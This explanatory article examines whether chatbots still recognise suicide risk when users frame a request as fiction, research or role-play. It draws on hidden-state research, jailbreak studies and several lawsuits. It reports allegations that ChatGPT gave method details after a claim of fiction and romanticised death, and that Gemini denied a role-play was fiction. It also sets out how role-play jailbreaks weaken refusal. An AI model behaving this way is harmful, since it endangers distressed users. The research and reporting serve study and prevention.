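# Fiction, research and persona framing in chatbot conversations about suicide: does the model still recognise the risk?

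## How chatbots handle talk of suicide, and what a frame changes

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and generate replies piece by piece. Some people tell chatbots that they are thinking about suicide. They may say so plainly or use a frame, which is a statement or setting that presents the conversation as something other than a sincere personal request, such as a story, a research question or a role-play with an invented character. The question is whether the model still recognises the risk under the frame and, if it does, why the reply may not address it.

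Suppose a person types, "I won't be here by the time the clocks change." Sent on its own to a general-purpose chatbot, this may well be a disclosure, a message in which a person reveals their own suicidal thoughts, self-harm or distress. The person may also be moving abroad, so a careful reply would ask. If the message comes with a note that it is dialogue for a novel and needs a better rhythm, it is most likely dialogue, since despairing characters are common in novels. The message is harder to interpret if the person sends it during a weeks-long scene with a companion chatbot, one offered as a friend, partner or fictional character for continuing conversation. It could be part of the story or a statement about the person's own life, and the person may not have separated the two either.

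Readers in distress can call or text 988 in the United States or Canada, contact Samaritans in the United Kingdom, or find a local line through the Find A Helpline directory. If the danger is immediate, they should call emergency services.

Even without a frame, chatbots respond inconsistently when users disclose suicidal thoughts. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that, in real conversations, chatbots acknowledged the painful feelings in 66.2% of such cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. In 9.9%, they encouraged or facilitated self-harm. The logs were chosen for delusional spirals and are probably worse than ordinary use, so these rates may not apply more widely.

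### Three places where the danger can register

Companies shape the behaviour of the model that writes a chatbot's replies mostly through training. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions and to use supportive language. Anthropic, which makes Claude, combines training with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before every conversation.

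OpenAI admits that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT may correctly give a hotline when someone first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that goes against its safety training. A request can also look ordinary without the earlier warning signs, which may be in a different chat. For such cases, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a separate model that writes short factual notes on earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT can use later when the concern is serious.

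A moderation classifier is a separate program that scores messages for types of content, such as self-harm, and can flag them, but doesn't write to the user. Anthropic runs one on Claude.ai that flags possible suicidal thoughts and fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm. Anthropic's protocol for suicide and self-harm risk also includes people who want advice on helping someone else. This avoids much of the difficulty with frames, because the classifier doesn't have to determine whether someone is really writing a novel. A flag leads to a banner with helplines, which is only a small inconvenience to a real novelist. The score at which a message is flagged matters more when a flag does more than show a banner. OpenAI uses classifiers to block replies, and it has reported cases where a reply got through because the classifier scored the content as less severe than it was.

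The response to a flag depends on the product and sometimes on its staff. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adult users name a friend or relative in advance. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this contact, and a small team of trained reviewers looks at the situation. OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a brief message with no chat details.

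These layers can respond differently to the same conversation. A model can continue a scene while a helpline banner is on the same screen, and it can also respond well to a message that no classifier flagged. A transcript may contain only the replies, so it is poor evidence about the other layers. Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit working on guidance across the industry, describes products as detecting and responding to risk in different and often opaque ways, so one can't assume that two products work alike.

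### What each frame asks of the model

Under a fiction frame, the user asks for text in a character's voice. The model has to make the character's despair convincing to write it well, but to keep the user safe it also has to track whether the character's circumstances are becoming the user's own, for instance when details in the story match what the user has said about their week. Fiction has drawn more public attention than the other frames, partly because the parents of the teenager Adam Raine allege in their lawsuit against OpenAI that fictional framing played a part in his conversations with ChatGPT.

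In a research or academic frame, the user asks for facts in their own voice and gives a reason, such as a thesis or a prevention course. The model has to respond even though it usually cannot check that reason. In its tests, Anthropic classes fiction and research requests as ambiguous, along with indirect expressions of distress. Its late-2025 models responded appropriately to single messages of clear risk 98.6% to 99.3% of the time and refused at most 0.075% of benign requests, but Anthropic published no separate score for the ambiguous group. In longer conversations of varying severity, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios and Sonnet 4.5 in 78%.

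A persona is a character that the chatbot plays. A user who sets one up, for example by telling a general-purpose chatbot to answer as a gruff detective, knows it is a pretence and can withdraw the instruction. The model has to stay in character but still be able to drop the character if the user seems to be in trouble.

A persona supplied by the product is different because the company or another user wrote the character before the person arrived. Character.AI, a companion app, hosts tens of millions of user-made characters. Someone talking to one may never have asked for fiction. They may have come for a friend and mean what they say literally, even though the model has been instructed to play a part.

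Companion apps, which supply a persona, averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation, compared with 5.0 for general-purpose chatbots, in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026). The study compared Replika and three Character.AI personas (a best friend, a therapist and a "bully cheerleader") with four general-purpose chatbots. A language model played users with suicidal thoughts or plans in 960 conversations of 20 turns each, and another model judged the transcripts.

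That gap is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the persona, because the apps also differ in their underlying models and product design. Grok 4.3 in its default mode averaged 12.0, the same as the lowest-scoring companion set-up. So a chatbot can do badly without a companion persona, and the comparison doesn't show how much a persona contributes.

### What would count as recognising the risk

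When a chatbot carries on with the story, it may be that nothing in the model's processing marked the message as dangerous, or that something did and the model continued anyway. The reply alone doesn't show which failure occurred, but researchers have three other sources of evidence: the model's answer when someone asks about the danger directly, its reasoning trace, and its hidden states.

The easiest way to check whether a model recognises the risk is to give it the same message and ask about it, for example whether the message could lead to harm. But the question changes the task. A model that would assess the risk correctly when asked may produce no assessment when a user asks only for a better line of dialogue.

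A reasoning trace is text that some models write before their final answer, which ties it more closely to that answer. If the trace mentions that the user may be in danger, that information was at least available when the model wrote the answer. But the trace is also generated text, not a record of the computation, so it can omit things that influenced the answer or include concern that had no effect on it.

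A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of stages called layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, often thousands long. This list is the hidden state. Nobody can read it by eye, but if it had only two numbers, each message could be plotted as a dot on a graph. Suppose we plotted a hundred harmful requests in red and a hundred harmless ones in green. If the model's processing separated the two kinds, the dots would form two clusters.

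Researchers call the arrow from the middle of the green cluster to the middle of the red one a direction. If the green middle is at (1, 1) and the red middle at (4, 3), the direction is (3, 2), or three steps across and two up. How far a new dot lies along the arrow gives a rough score for how much it resembles the harmful group.

Clusters show that an outside observer can sort the messages, but not that the model's later processing uses the difference. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) trained simple classifiers on hidden states and found that information about self-harm comes together in the last 3% to 7% of a model's layers. This finding also leaves open what the model does with that information.

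Researchers test that by steering, which means changing hidden states while the model runs to see what they cause. For example, they can add the arrow (3, 2) to a green dot, which moves it towards the red cluster, then let the model finish and see whether its answer changes. They can also remove whatever part of a hidden state lies along the arrow, which they call ablation.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used these tools to test whether a model represents harmfulness separately from its tendency to refuse. They examined harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, requests tended to cluster by harmfulness, so an accepted harmful request was grouped with other harmful requests. A few tokens later, after the formatting markers that close the user's turn,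 they tended to cluster by whether the model would refuse, so the same request was grouped with other accepted ones.

This gives two directions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. In Llama 2, one of the models studied, their similarity is only about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means pointing the same way and 0 means unrelated. Steering experiments also supported the separation. When asked whether a request to make a cake could cause harm, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". *HARC* (2026) also treats harmfulness and refusal as separable directions.

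The same test shows that a model's direct answer can be misleading. Asked whether a request to make a bomb was harmful, the model answered "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". Zhao and colleagues explain that this direction makes the model produce words that express refusal, which in this set-up included "No". On this account, the new answer did not mean that the model judged the request harmless. The model's answer, the content of its hidden states and its later behaviour can therefore each change without the others. These experiments used fairly small models and ordinary harmful requests, which differ from signs that a person is at risk.

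### Why refusing suits a request for methods and fails a disclosure

A refusal is a reply that declines the requested help. Refusing is right when someone asks for a method of suicide, because they could use the information outside the conversation. But someone who discloses suicidal thoughts often asks for nothing that a chatbot should withhold, so refusing would mean declining to talk with them.

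OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, drew this line in its October 2025 version. Faced with a request for methods, the model should decline, express concern, give crisis lines and offer to keep talking. In conversations about mental health it "should never change or quit the conversation". OpenAI listed a reply that professes discomfort and changes the subject as a violation, and likewise a curt statement that the chatbot is no therapist, with a hotline attached. (The company reorganised the document on 29 October 2026, as OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced, so this is the older wording.)

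People who have been close to suicide seem to want something similar. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) reports a survey in which participants ranked six possible replies to a disclosure. Acknowledging the person and then showing crisis resources came first, ahead of showing the resources straight away. Participants with no suicidal thoughts in the past year preferred replies that pointed to resources or handed the person over to someone else, by an average of 1.30 rank places. Among participants with two or more markers of risk, that preference was only 0.07 places.

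Developers should not simply switch refusal off. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, gave eight models social-media posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Most of the models rarely refused, but Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, failed to engage with 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on the dataset. The researchers then built a refusal direction from general harmful requests, excluding anything about suicide, and it still predicted which disclosures the models would refuse.

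Ablating that direction in Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B cut outright refusals to below 1% but made the replies worse. On posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that an automated judge flagged for problems such as inattention or false information rose from 45% to 71% in Phi-4-mini and from 48% to 72% in Llama-3.1-8B. Their replies also named the risk of suicide less often. Written instructions worked far better. When Goel and colleagues gave all eight models a label for each post and a protocol developed with clinicians, covering how to acknowledge the disclosure, check on immediate safety and point to support, the flagged share fell to between 1.9% and 6.6%.

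## What happened in the court cases

Families have sued OpenAI, Google and Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, after relatives who had talked to chatbots died by suicide. Several of the disputes involve a fiction, research or persona frame. Most of the public evidence comes from complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. The plaintiffs' lawyers choose which messages to quote, and nobody has tested their account at that stage. The company then files an answer or asks the judge to dismiss the case. A judge who lets the case continue has decided only that the allegations could support a claim if they are true. Suicide usually has several causes, and a chat log can't show how much any one of them mattered.

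### Raine v. OpenAI: fiction after months of disclosure

Adam Raine, a high-school student in California, died in April 2025, aged 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. In the *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers at Edelson PC allege that he began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and was confiding in it within months. The model was GPT-4o.

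The alleged disclosures began well before any mention of fiction. In December 2024 he wrote that he found it calming to know that suicide was possible. ChatGPT warmly told him that many anxious people find comfort in imagining an "escape hatch". On 10 March 2025 he asked whether ChatGPT would consider him suicidal. It replied that he was describing suicidal ideation, and when he mentioned his preparations, it said this sounded like "active suicidal ideation". He also sent messages saying that he meant to die that night. ChatGPT allegedly responded to each one by gently suggesting that he reach out for help, then continued the conversation.

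The exchange about fiction took place around 21 March. According to the lawyers, he asked a general question about methods and ChatGPT answered it, then offered help with realism if he was asking as a writer and support if he was asking for personal reasons. When he asked something more specific, ChatGPT at first resisted and gave crisis resources. He replied that the question was about a fictional character, and ChatGPT then gave him the details.

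According to the family, ChatGPT mentioned writing first and he took it up shortly afterwards. Edelson PC goes further and alleges that ChatGPT taught him how to get round its safeguards. The quoted messages support the order of events better than they support the claim that ChatGPT taught him this. Asking someone whether a question is for a story or for themselves is a reasonable way to find out what they need. But ChatGPT allegedly offered to help with the story at the same time, and then accepted his answer without question eleven days after telling him that he sounded actively suicidal. The lawyers also briefly summarise ChatGPT's initial resistance in brackets instead of quoting it, so readers can't judge how firm it was.

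The reply of 10 March is probably the clearest sign in the case that GPT-4o could recognise the risk. But he had asked it directly, so the reply doesn't show that the model made a similar assessment on 21 March.

It is also unclear from the quoted chats how much of the earlier conversation the model used. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT had the full history of his suicidal thoughts, and that its memory feature had stored his age and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline". Elsewhere they allege that OpenAI had programmed it to ignore accumulated evidence and assume innocent intent in each new interaction. Both allegations could be true if the model had access to the information but didn't use it.

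Fiction accounts for only a small part of what the Raines allege. ChatGPT had reportedly been answering their son's questions about methods for months without him mentioning a story, and it sometimes included crisis resources. After the exchange on 21 March, he told ChatGPT about several suicide attempts, and it allegedly discouraged him from leaving a sign that his family might find. When he described a plan for his own death in April, ChatGPT compared it to planning the end of a story, although he wasn't claiming to write one. In his last conversation with ChatGPT, it allegedly wrote that it knew what he was asking and still answered a technical question. If the quotations are accurate, a model that responded correctly to every claim of fiction could still have given most of these replies.

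#### The flags

The family's lawyers allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. Of these, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The lawyers also count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT.

Just over half of the 377 messages (196) scored 50% or less, so the total includes many weak signals. The lawyers don't say how many of the 377 were his and how many were ChatGPT's, or how many messages the system scored in total. A score describes the text, not the chance that its writer will attempt suicide, so a passage from a novel could also score 90%.

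Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI's systems recorded all this in real time. The timing matters because OpenAI also offers its moderation tool to outside developers, so someone could have run the chats through it later. In that case, the scores would show what the classifier was able to catch, but OpenAI could say that it had no such warning at the time. If the scores date from the conversations, the family has a much stronger case that the company had the information and didn't act on it.

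OpenAI's moderation system allegedly scored the last photograph he sent at 0% for self-harm risk, although it showed preparations for suicide. The lawyers argue that OpenAI could have analysed whole conversations, and that months of earlier messages would have made the photograph's meaning plain. ChatGPT allegedly acknowledged what he was asking in the exchange about the photograph, so its reply seems to have reflected a danger that the moderation system missed. On 21 March, by contrast, ChatGPT allegedly continued the conversation on the basis of a fictional explanation while the moderation system was flagging a growing number of messages.

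According to the lawyers, none of these flags led OpenAI's systems to stop a conversation. They point out that ChatGPT would refuse a request for the full text of a copyrighted book. The comparison shows that OpenAI could make ChatGPT reliably decline some requests, but not how ChatGPT should respond when a user discloses that they are suicidal.

#### The instructions and the tests

The Raines attribute ChatGPT's behaviour partly to OpenAI's written rules. Their lawyers say that from July 2022 to May 2024, the company's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm content outright. Five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI published rules instructing ChatGPT to give users space to feel heard and not to quit the conversation. In February 2025, it allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instead told ChatGPT to take extra care with them. The older rule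 might have prevented the replies about methods, but refusing would have been a poor response to their son's first disclosure in December.

The rules most relevant to a fictional framing concern intent. The lawyers allege that OpenAI told the model to "assume best intentions" and forbade it from asking users to clarify what they meant. If so, the rules barred the most obvious way of finding out whether a story was about the user. Yet in the message of 21 March, as the lawyers quote it, ChatGPT came close to asking this when it raised the possibility of a personal reason. It allegedly then failed to connect his answer to what he had already told it.

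The complaint also cites two test results from the documentation OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-4o had a success rate of 100% on single prompts that sought self-harm instructions, but 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely on isolated prompts before release, but the scores alone can't prove this. The drop does fit the family's account, in which the first reply often contained some resistance and a later one did not.

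#### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

In its answer, filed on 25 November 2025, OpenAI called Adam Raine's death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Claims Journal (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. OpenAI also contends that he used a pretence to get around the safeguards. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* quotes a defence in which OpenAI attributes the harm, to the extent that it had any single cause, to "misuse" and "unforeseeable use", among other things.

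The count of more than 100 referrals is consistent with the family's account, because their own lawyers describe ChatGPT suggesting help and then continuing the conversation. The count omits the important part, which is what followed each referral.

If a jury accepts that ChatGPT suggested writing as a possible reason before he gave it, OpenAI will find it harder to rely on his pretence, because it will struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen such a reply. But if the full transcripts show that he had already said he was asking for fiction or academic work, ChatGPT's suggestion on 21 March would look less like the source of the idea.

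The full transcripts could therefore lead to a different account of what happened. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint used selective portions of the chats, and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal (out of public view). On 17 December 2025, OpenAI added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, and that the company would follow the court's decision on what should become public.

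The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) later grouped the case with other suits against OpenAI, over the Raines' opposition, and paused them all until a trial judge took over. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the suits share common questions about GPT-4o. On 1 December 2026, The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that 33 cases had been coordinated before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco.

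A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a plaintiff must show that a defect caused harm, but not that the company was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside that law. The families argue that choices such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety are design defects. At the start of December, the product-or-service question was still open, and the competing accounts of the fiction exchange had not been tested at trial.

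### Other ChatGPT cases: a therapist, a philosopher and a lullaby

Sophie Rottenberg, who died in early 2025 aged 29, had spent months talking to ChatGPT, which had been prompted to act as a therapist called Harry. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, described the conversations in a *New York Times* essay in August 2025. Although Harry was fictional, Sophie told him about her own suicidal thoughts and a plan, which she kept from her human therapist.

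Many of the replies Reiley describes sound caring and sensible. ChatGPT encouraged her daughter to seek professional support and reach out to other people. It also helped her revise a farewell letter. Reiley complains that the chatbot helped her daughter hide how bad things were, and that a human therapist who heard the same things would have had a duty to do more than encourage her. She doesn't claim that the chatbot killed her daughter. This account comes from an essay with selected excerpts, and OpenAI's answer in Raine doesn't address it.

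The therapist persona apparently didn't stop ChatGPT from recognising what she said, and it seems to have made the model attend to her distress. ChatGPT talked like a therapist but had no way to call a colleague, a relative or an ambulance. The excerpts don't show whether it would have answered differently without the persona.

A newer case concerns a persona that the user allegedly never asked for. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits against OpenAI in October 2026, one for the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died that April. He had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. The family alleges that after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor and brought up dark existential ideas unprompted. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for a life lived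 well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

In late March 2026, according to the suit, Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts and asked ChatGPT directly whether he should end his life. The San Francisco Focal reports allegations that ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert emergency services, and that it romanticised death through stories about ancient philosophers. In April, ChatGPT allegedly helped with a request in which he referred openly to his own death.

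Philosophy isn't quite a frame in the way a novel is, because a person can discuss whether life has meaning for academic reasons, personal reasons or both, without saying which. The family alleges that the conversation stayed philosophical in tone after he made his personal reason explicit. If so, the difficulty was not a lack of information about what he meant. However, the public account gives only fragments of the chats, and the count of philosophical words shows how prominent the subject was, but not what ChatGPT said about it.

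Stephanie Gray sued OpenAI in California in January 2026 after her son, Austin Gordon, died at the age of 40. She alleges that ChatGPT came to present death to him as peaceful and reworked *Goodnight Moon*, a children's book he had loved, into a lullaby about dying. OpenAI called the situation tragic and said it was reviewing the filing.

The central allegation is that ChatGPT wrote the lullaby for him and about him after he had discussed his own life and state of mind, though a classifier might score it much as it would score a poem by a stranger. The allegation doesn't depend on his having posed as an author, so the case is weak evidence that fictional framing deceives models. It is better evidence that a model can produce literary writing about a real person's death when nobody has claimed that it is fiction.

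### Companion characters: Garcia and Kentucky

The Raine suit followed an earlier wrongful-death case against an AI company, as Fortune (2025) noted. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died that February, aged 14, after months of conversations on Character.AI, many of them with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*.

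In this case, the fictional frame was built into the product. Another user had created the character, and Sewell also played a role, writing under a name that matched the character's. A notice in the app reminded users that what characters said was made up. Garcia alleges that the notice did not really protect users, because the characters presented themselves as real people, and some as therapists or romantic partners.

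He told the character that he sometimes thought about suicide. In the exchange that drew most attention, the chatbot recognised the subject, objected strongly and told him not to hurt himself, but it replied as Daenerys, within the romance. It did not step out of the role in that exchange to speak to a 14-year-old about getting help. Garcia also alleges that the character later returned to the subject, asked whether he had a plan, and responded to his doubts in a way that encouraged him.

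When a fictional queen begs her lover not to die, the line is good dialogue, but it is also a plausible response to a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. The transcript therefore doesn't show whether the model had assessed the danger to the boy or had only continued the scene.

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway rejected that argument at that early stage and let most of the claims go ahead (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). She said she was not yet prepared to hold that the output was speech. She also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

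The ruling was an important but narrow win for the plaintiffs. Conway didn't find that the app was defective or that it caused the death. Her reasoning doesn't bind the California court that is now considering whether ChatGPT is a product, although lawyers there can cite it. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, along with families in several other states, but they didn't publish the terms. The settlement means no jury will decide what the character's replies showed or whether the company should have interrupted them.

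Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued the same company, Character Technologies, in January 2026 under consumer-protection law, alleging that it had exposed children to harm, including encouragement of self-harm, while presenting the app as safe. The unredacted complaint became public in October 2026. Because such a suit concerns a company's practices across many users, the state doesn't have to prove what one character did to one child. The case is therefore a better place to look for evidence of what the company knew about its product, but a less useful guide to whether the model recognised a particular disclosure.

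The company has defended its platform as entertainment with safeguards for younger users. But Garcia's case suggests that a user can believe a notice that a character is invented and still describe real feelings to that character.

### Gavalas v. Google: a dispute over whether it was role-play

In Gavalas v. Google, the two sides disagree about what the frame was, which was mostly undisputed in the cases so far. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man from Florida, died in October 2025, about two months after he began using Google's chatbot, Gemini, for ordinary tasks such as shopping and travel planning. His father, Joel, sued Google in federal court in California in March 2026. He alleges that Gemini adopted a persona his son hadn't requested, spoke to him as a romantic partner, and drew him into a story about secret missions that he came to believe.

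Google said the conversations were part of a lengthy fantasy role-play. It also said Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had referred the user to a crisis hotline many times.

The complaint alleges that Jonathan asked Gemini whether they were engaged in a very realistic role-play. Gemini told him they were not, and treated the question as a sign of a psychological problem. If the complaint quotes the exchange fairly, Gemini had a simple chance to confirm that the story was fiction and instead denied it. Later, he allegedly told Gemini that he was frightened of dying, and it reassured him while staying within the story.

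Google could still be right that much of the conversation began as play, or that Gemini identified itself as an AI at other points. But people can enter a fiction knowingly and, over several weeks, forget that it is fiction. One would therefore have to know who started the role-play, what the user believed on the days when Gemini gave the most serious replies, and the order in which the reminders, the hotline referrals and the alleged denial came.

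The father's lawyers also allege that the conversations never triggered any self-harm detection or brought in a human reviewer. Google's statement about hotline referrals could still be true, because the model can write a referral without a flag from a classifier. In Raine, by contrast, the family alleges that a classifier produced hundreds of flags and that these led to no action.

### What each record shows

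The public records can't establish whether a model represented the danger internally when it continued a story, because they don't include the model's hidden states. They include flags, which show that a classifier scored the text, and transcripts, which show the model's replies. Sometimes, as on 10 March in the Raine case, the model stated the risk in its reply.

| Case | Frame and who introduced it | What the person had disclosed | What the record shows | Latest known status |
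|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raine v. OpenAI | Fiction, which ChatGPT allegedly mentioned first and the user then claimed | Suicidal thoughts, preparations and intent, over about three months | Selected chats and alleged classifier scores; OpenAI cites over 100 referrals to help | One of 33 coordinated suits in San Francisco |
| Sophie Rottenberg | Therapist persona, set up by prompt | Suicidal thoughts and a plan, told to the persona | Excerpts in her mother's essay | An essay, not a court filing |
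| Habib v. OpenAI | Philosophy mentor, allegedly adopted by ChatGPT | Suicidal thoughts, stated directly | Allegations and fragments of chats | Announced October 2026; coordinated with Raine |
| Gray v. OpenAI (Austin Gordon) | Literary text about the user; the claim doesn't rest on a pretence of fiction | His own life and state of mind | Selected chats, including the lullaby | Filed January 2026 |
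| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Companion character, supplied by the product | Suicidal thoughts, told to the character | Selected chats; no finding on cause | Settled in 2026, terms not public |
| Kentucky v. Character Technologies | Companion characters, supplied by the product | Concerns many users | The state's allegations about company practices | Complaint unredacted October 2026 |
| Gavalas v. Google | Disputed: Google calls it role-play, the family says Gemini denied that | Fear of dying, allegedly | Selected chats; Google cites hotline referrals | Filed March 2026 |

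## The main views on what a frame does

Explanations of how a frame works inside a model come mostly from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give an answer it would normally refuse. Many jailbreaks use a story, a role or a claimed professional purpose. Researchers disagree about whether such a frame makes the harm harder for the model to recognise, or stops the model from refusing even though it recognises the harm. Some clinical researchers doubt that either explanation applies when the user is in distress. People also disagree about what chatbots and their makers should do when a user states a frame, which depends partly on facts about users and partly on values.

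### The older idea: competing objectives and gaps in safety training

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that safety training failed in that year's chatbots, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, because of competing objectives and what they called mismatched generalisation. Current explanations draw heavily on this account.

Competing objectives arise because a chatbot is trained to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. It can usually do all three at once, but a jailbreak makes them conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or writing an unlikely continuation of the text. Wei and colleagues explained a widely shared role-play jailbreak this way. Because the model was trained to follow instructions, it tended to follow the prompt's long instructions for playing a character, and once the reply had begun in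 the character's voice, a refusal was unlikely to come next.

Mismatched generalisation occurs because models learn from a far wider range of text than their safety training includes. A model may therefore be able to answer an unusual kind of request without having learned to refuse it. The main example in *Jailbroken* is text in a computer encoding, which GPT-4 could read and answer although its safety training probably included nothing like it.

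Wei and colleagues tested these ideas by using them to design new jailbreaks, which succeeded on over 96% of the harmful prompts, including all 32 adapted from the companies' own safety tests. The models they tested are long out of date, and they counted any on-topic answer as a success, even if it was inaccurate. Their prediction about larger models has lasted better. They argued that making models larger wouldn't remove competing objectives, because the conflict lies in what training rewards, and that it could widen the gaps in coverage by adding abilities that safety training doesn't reach.

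*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats this as a leading hypothesis, and illustrates competing objectives with a harmful request disguised as an educational question. It also says that researchers don't yet understand the specific reasons for these failures well enough. This is partly because Wei and colleagues looked only at prompts and replies, which don't show whether the model had recognised the harm.

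The term "mismatched generalisation" is ambiguous in the same way. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) uses it for a model that recognises a harmful request but fails to refuse it, although the term sounds like a failure to notice the harm. Researchers had to look inside the model to tell these two failures apart.

### The model registers the harm but doesn't refuse

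According to Zhao and colleagues, some jailbreaks weaken a model's refusal signal but leave its internal representation of harm largely intact. Because harmfulness and refusal have separate directions in the model's hidden states, a prompt can reduce one without reducing the other.

Zhao and colleagues also suspect that refusal is a fairly shallow habit. In a discussion with readers of their work, they suggested that training teaches a model to produce certain words of refusal after certain prompts. A frame could then have a large effect just by changing what kind of text comes next. For example, a model speaking as a pirate captain would not usually open with an assistant's apology, whatever it has recognised about the request.

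Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, apply this idea to role-play. They use "safety relay" to mean the link between a model's internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests and its refusal of harmful ones. They pair each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, put both inside the same role-play instructions, and compare the model's hidden states at the request and at the markers just before the answer begins. They report that when role-play prevents a refusal, the hidden states for the two requests still differ strongly at the request, but the difference fades at the markers.

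Researchers can test this view by steering the model. If the model still registers the harm and only that signal's influence has faded, restoring the faded part just before the answer should bring back the refusal, even with the role-play instructions still in the prompt. Chowdhury and colleagues report that it does, though they don't claim to have found the mechanism that carries the signal. Some of their related edits also made models refuse harmless requests, so a restored refusal doesn't prove that the model is using what it registered about harm.

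Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view from reasoning traces in *Knowing-but-Doing*. In their account, the model often writes that a request is harmful and then writes a justification for complying. They reject the common explanation that a complicated context misleads the model. They classify the justifications using moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of how people excuse conduct they would normally condemn. For example, a model may write that it must answer to stay in character, or that nothing in a story can do real harm. Qin and colleagues use the theory to sort text and don't claim that models have real intentions.

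If they are right, the model should comply more often when it plays a villain than when it plays a virtuous character, because a villain has more excuses for complying. They therefore propose training the model to spot the excuse and then refuse in character, for reasons the character might have. The main weakness, which they acknowledge, is that a trace is only a proxy for the processing behind the answer.

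### The frame makes the request look less harmful

Ball and colleagues argue that effective jailbreaks lower the perceived harmfulness of a request in most of the models they studied. He, Xu and colleagues (2024) go further in *JailbreakLens*, saying that jailbreaks shift harmful requests towards the region of the hidden states where safe requests lie, and so deceive the model about whether the requests are harmful.

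There is good reason to expect something like this, because the same sentence means different things in a play and in a threatening letter, and a model has to account for the difference to interpret it correctly. A model that lowers its estimate of harm when it detects signs of fiction will usually be right, but a jailbreak can exploit this by imitating those signs.

Ball and colleagues mainly argue that jailbreaks that look nothing alike have similar effects inside a model. For each type of jailbreak, they averaged the difference between the model's hidden states for a request with the jailbreak and without it, which gave a direction for that type. Subtracting one type's direction also stopped most jailbreaks of other types, even when one was a role-play and another ended in a string of nonsense. They took this as a sign of a shared mechanism and tested whether it could be lower perceived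 harm. Removing the harmfulness component from each direction made the directions worse at stopping other jailbreaks in nearly all the models, but they still had some effect.

Ball and colleagues conclude that reducing the harm a model registers is central to a jailbreak's success but doesn't fully explain it. The jailbreaks that reduced registered harm most weren't reliably the most successful, and at least one that reduced it only a little worked very well. Ball and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model's training to follow instructions may outweigh the harm it registers, which is close to Zhao and colleagues' view.

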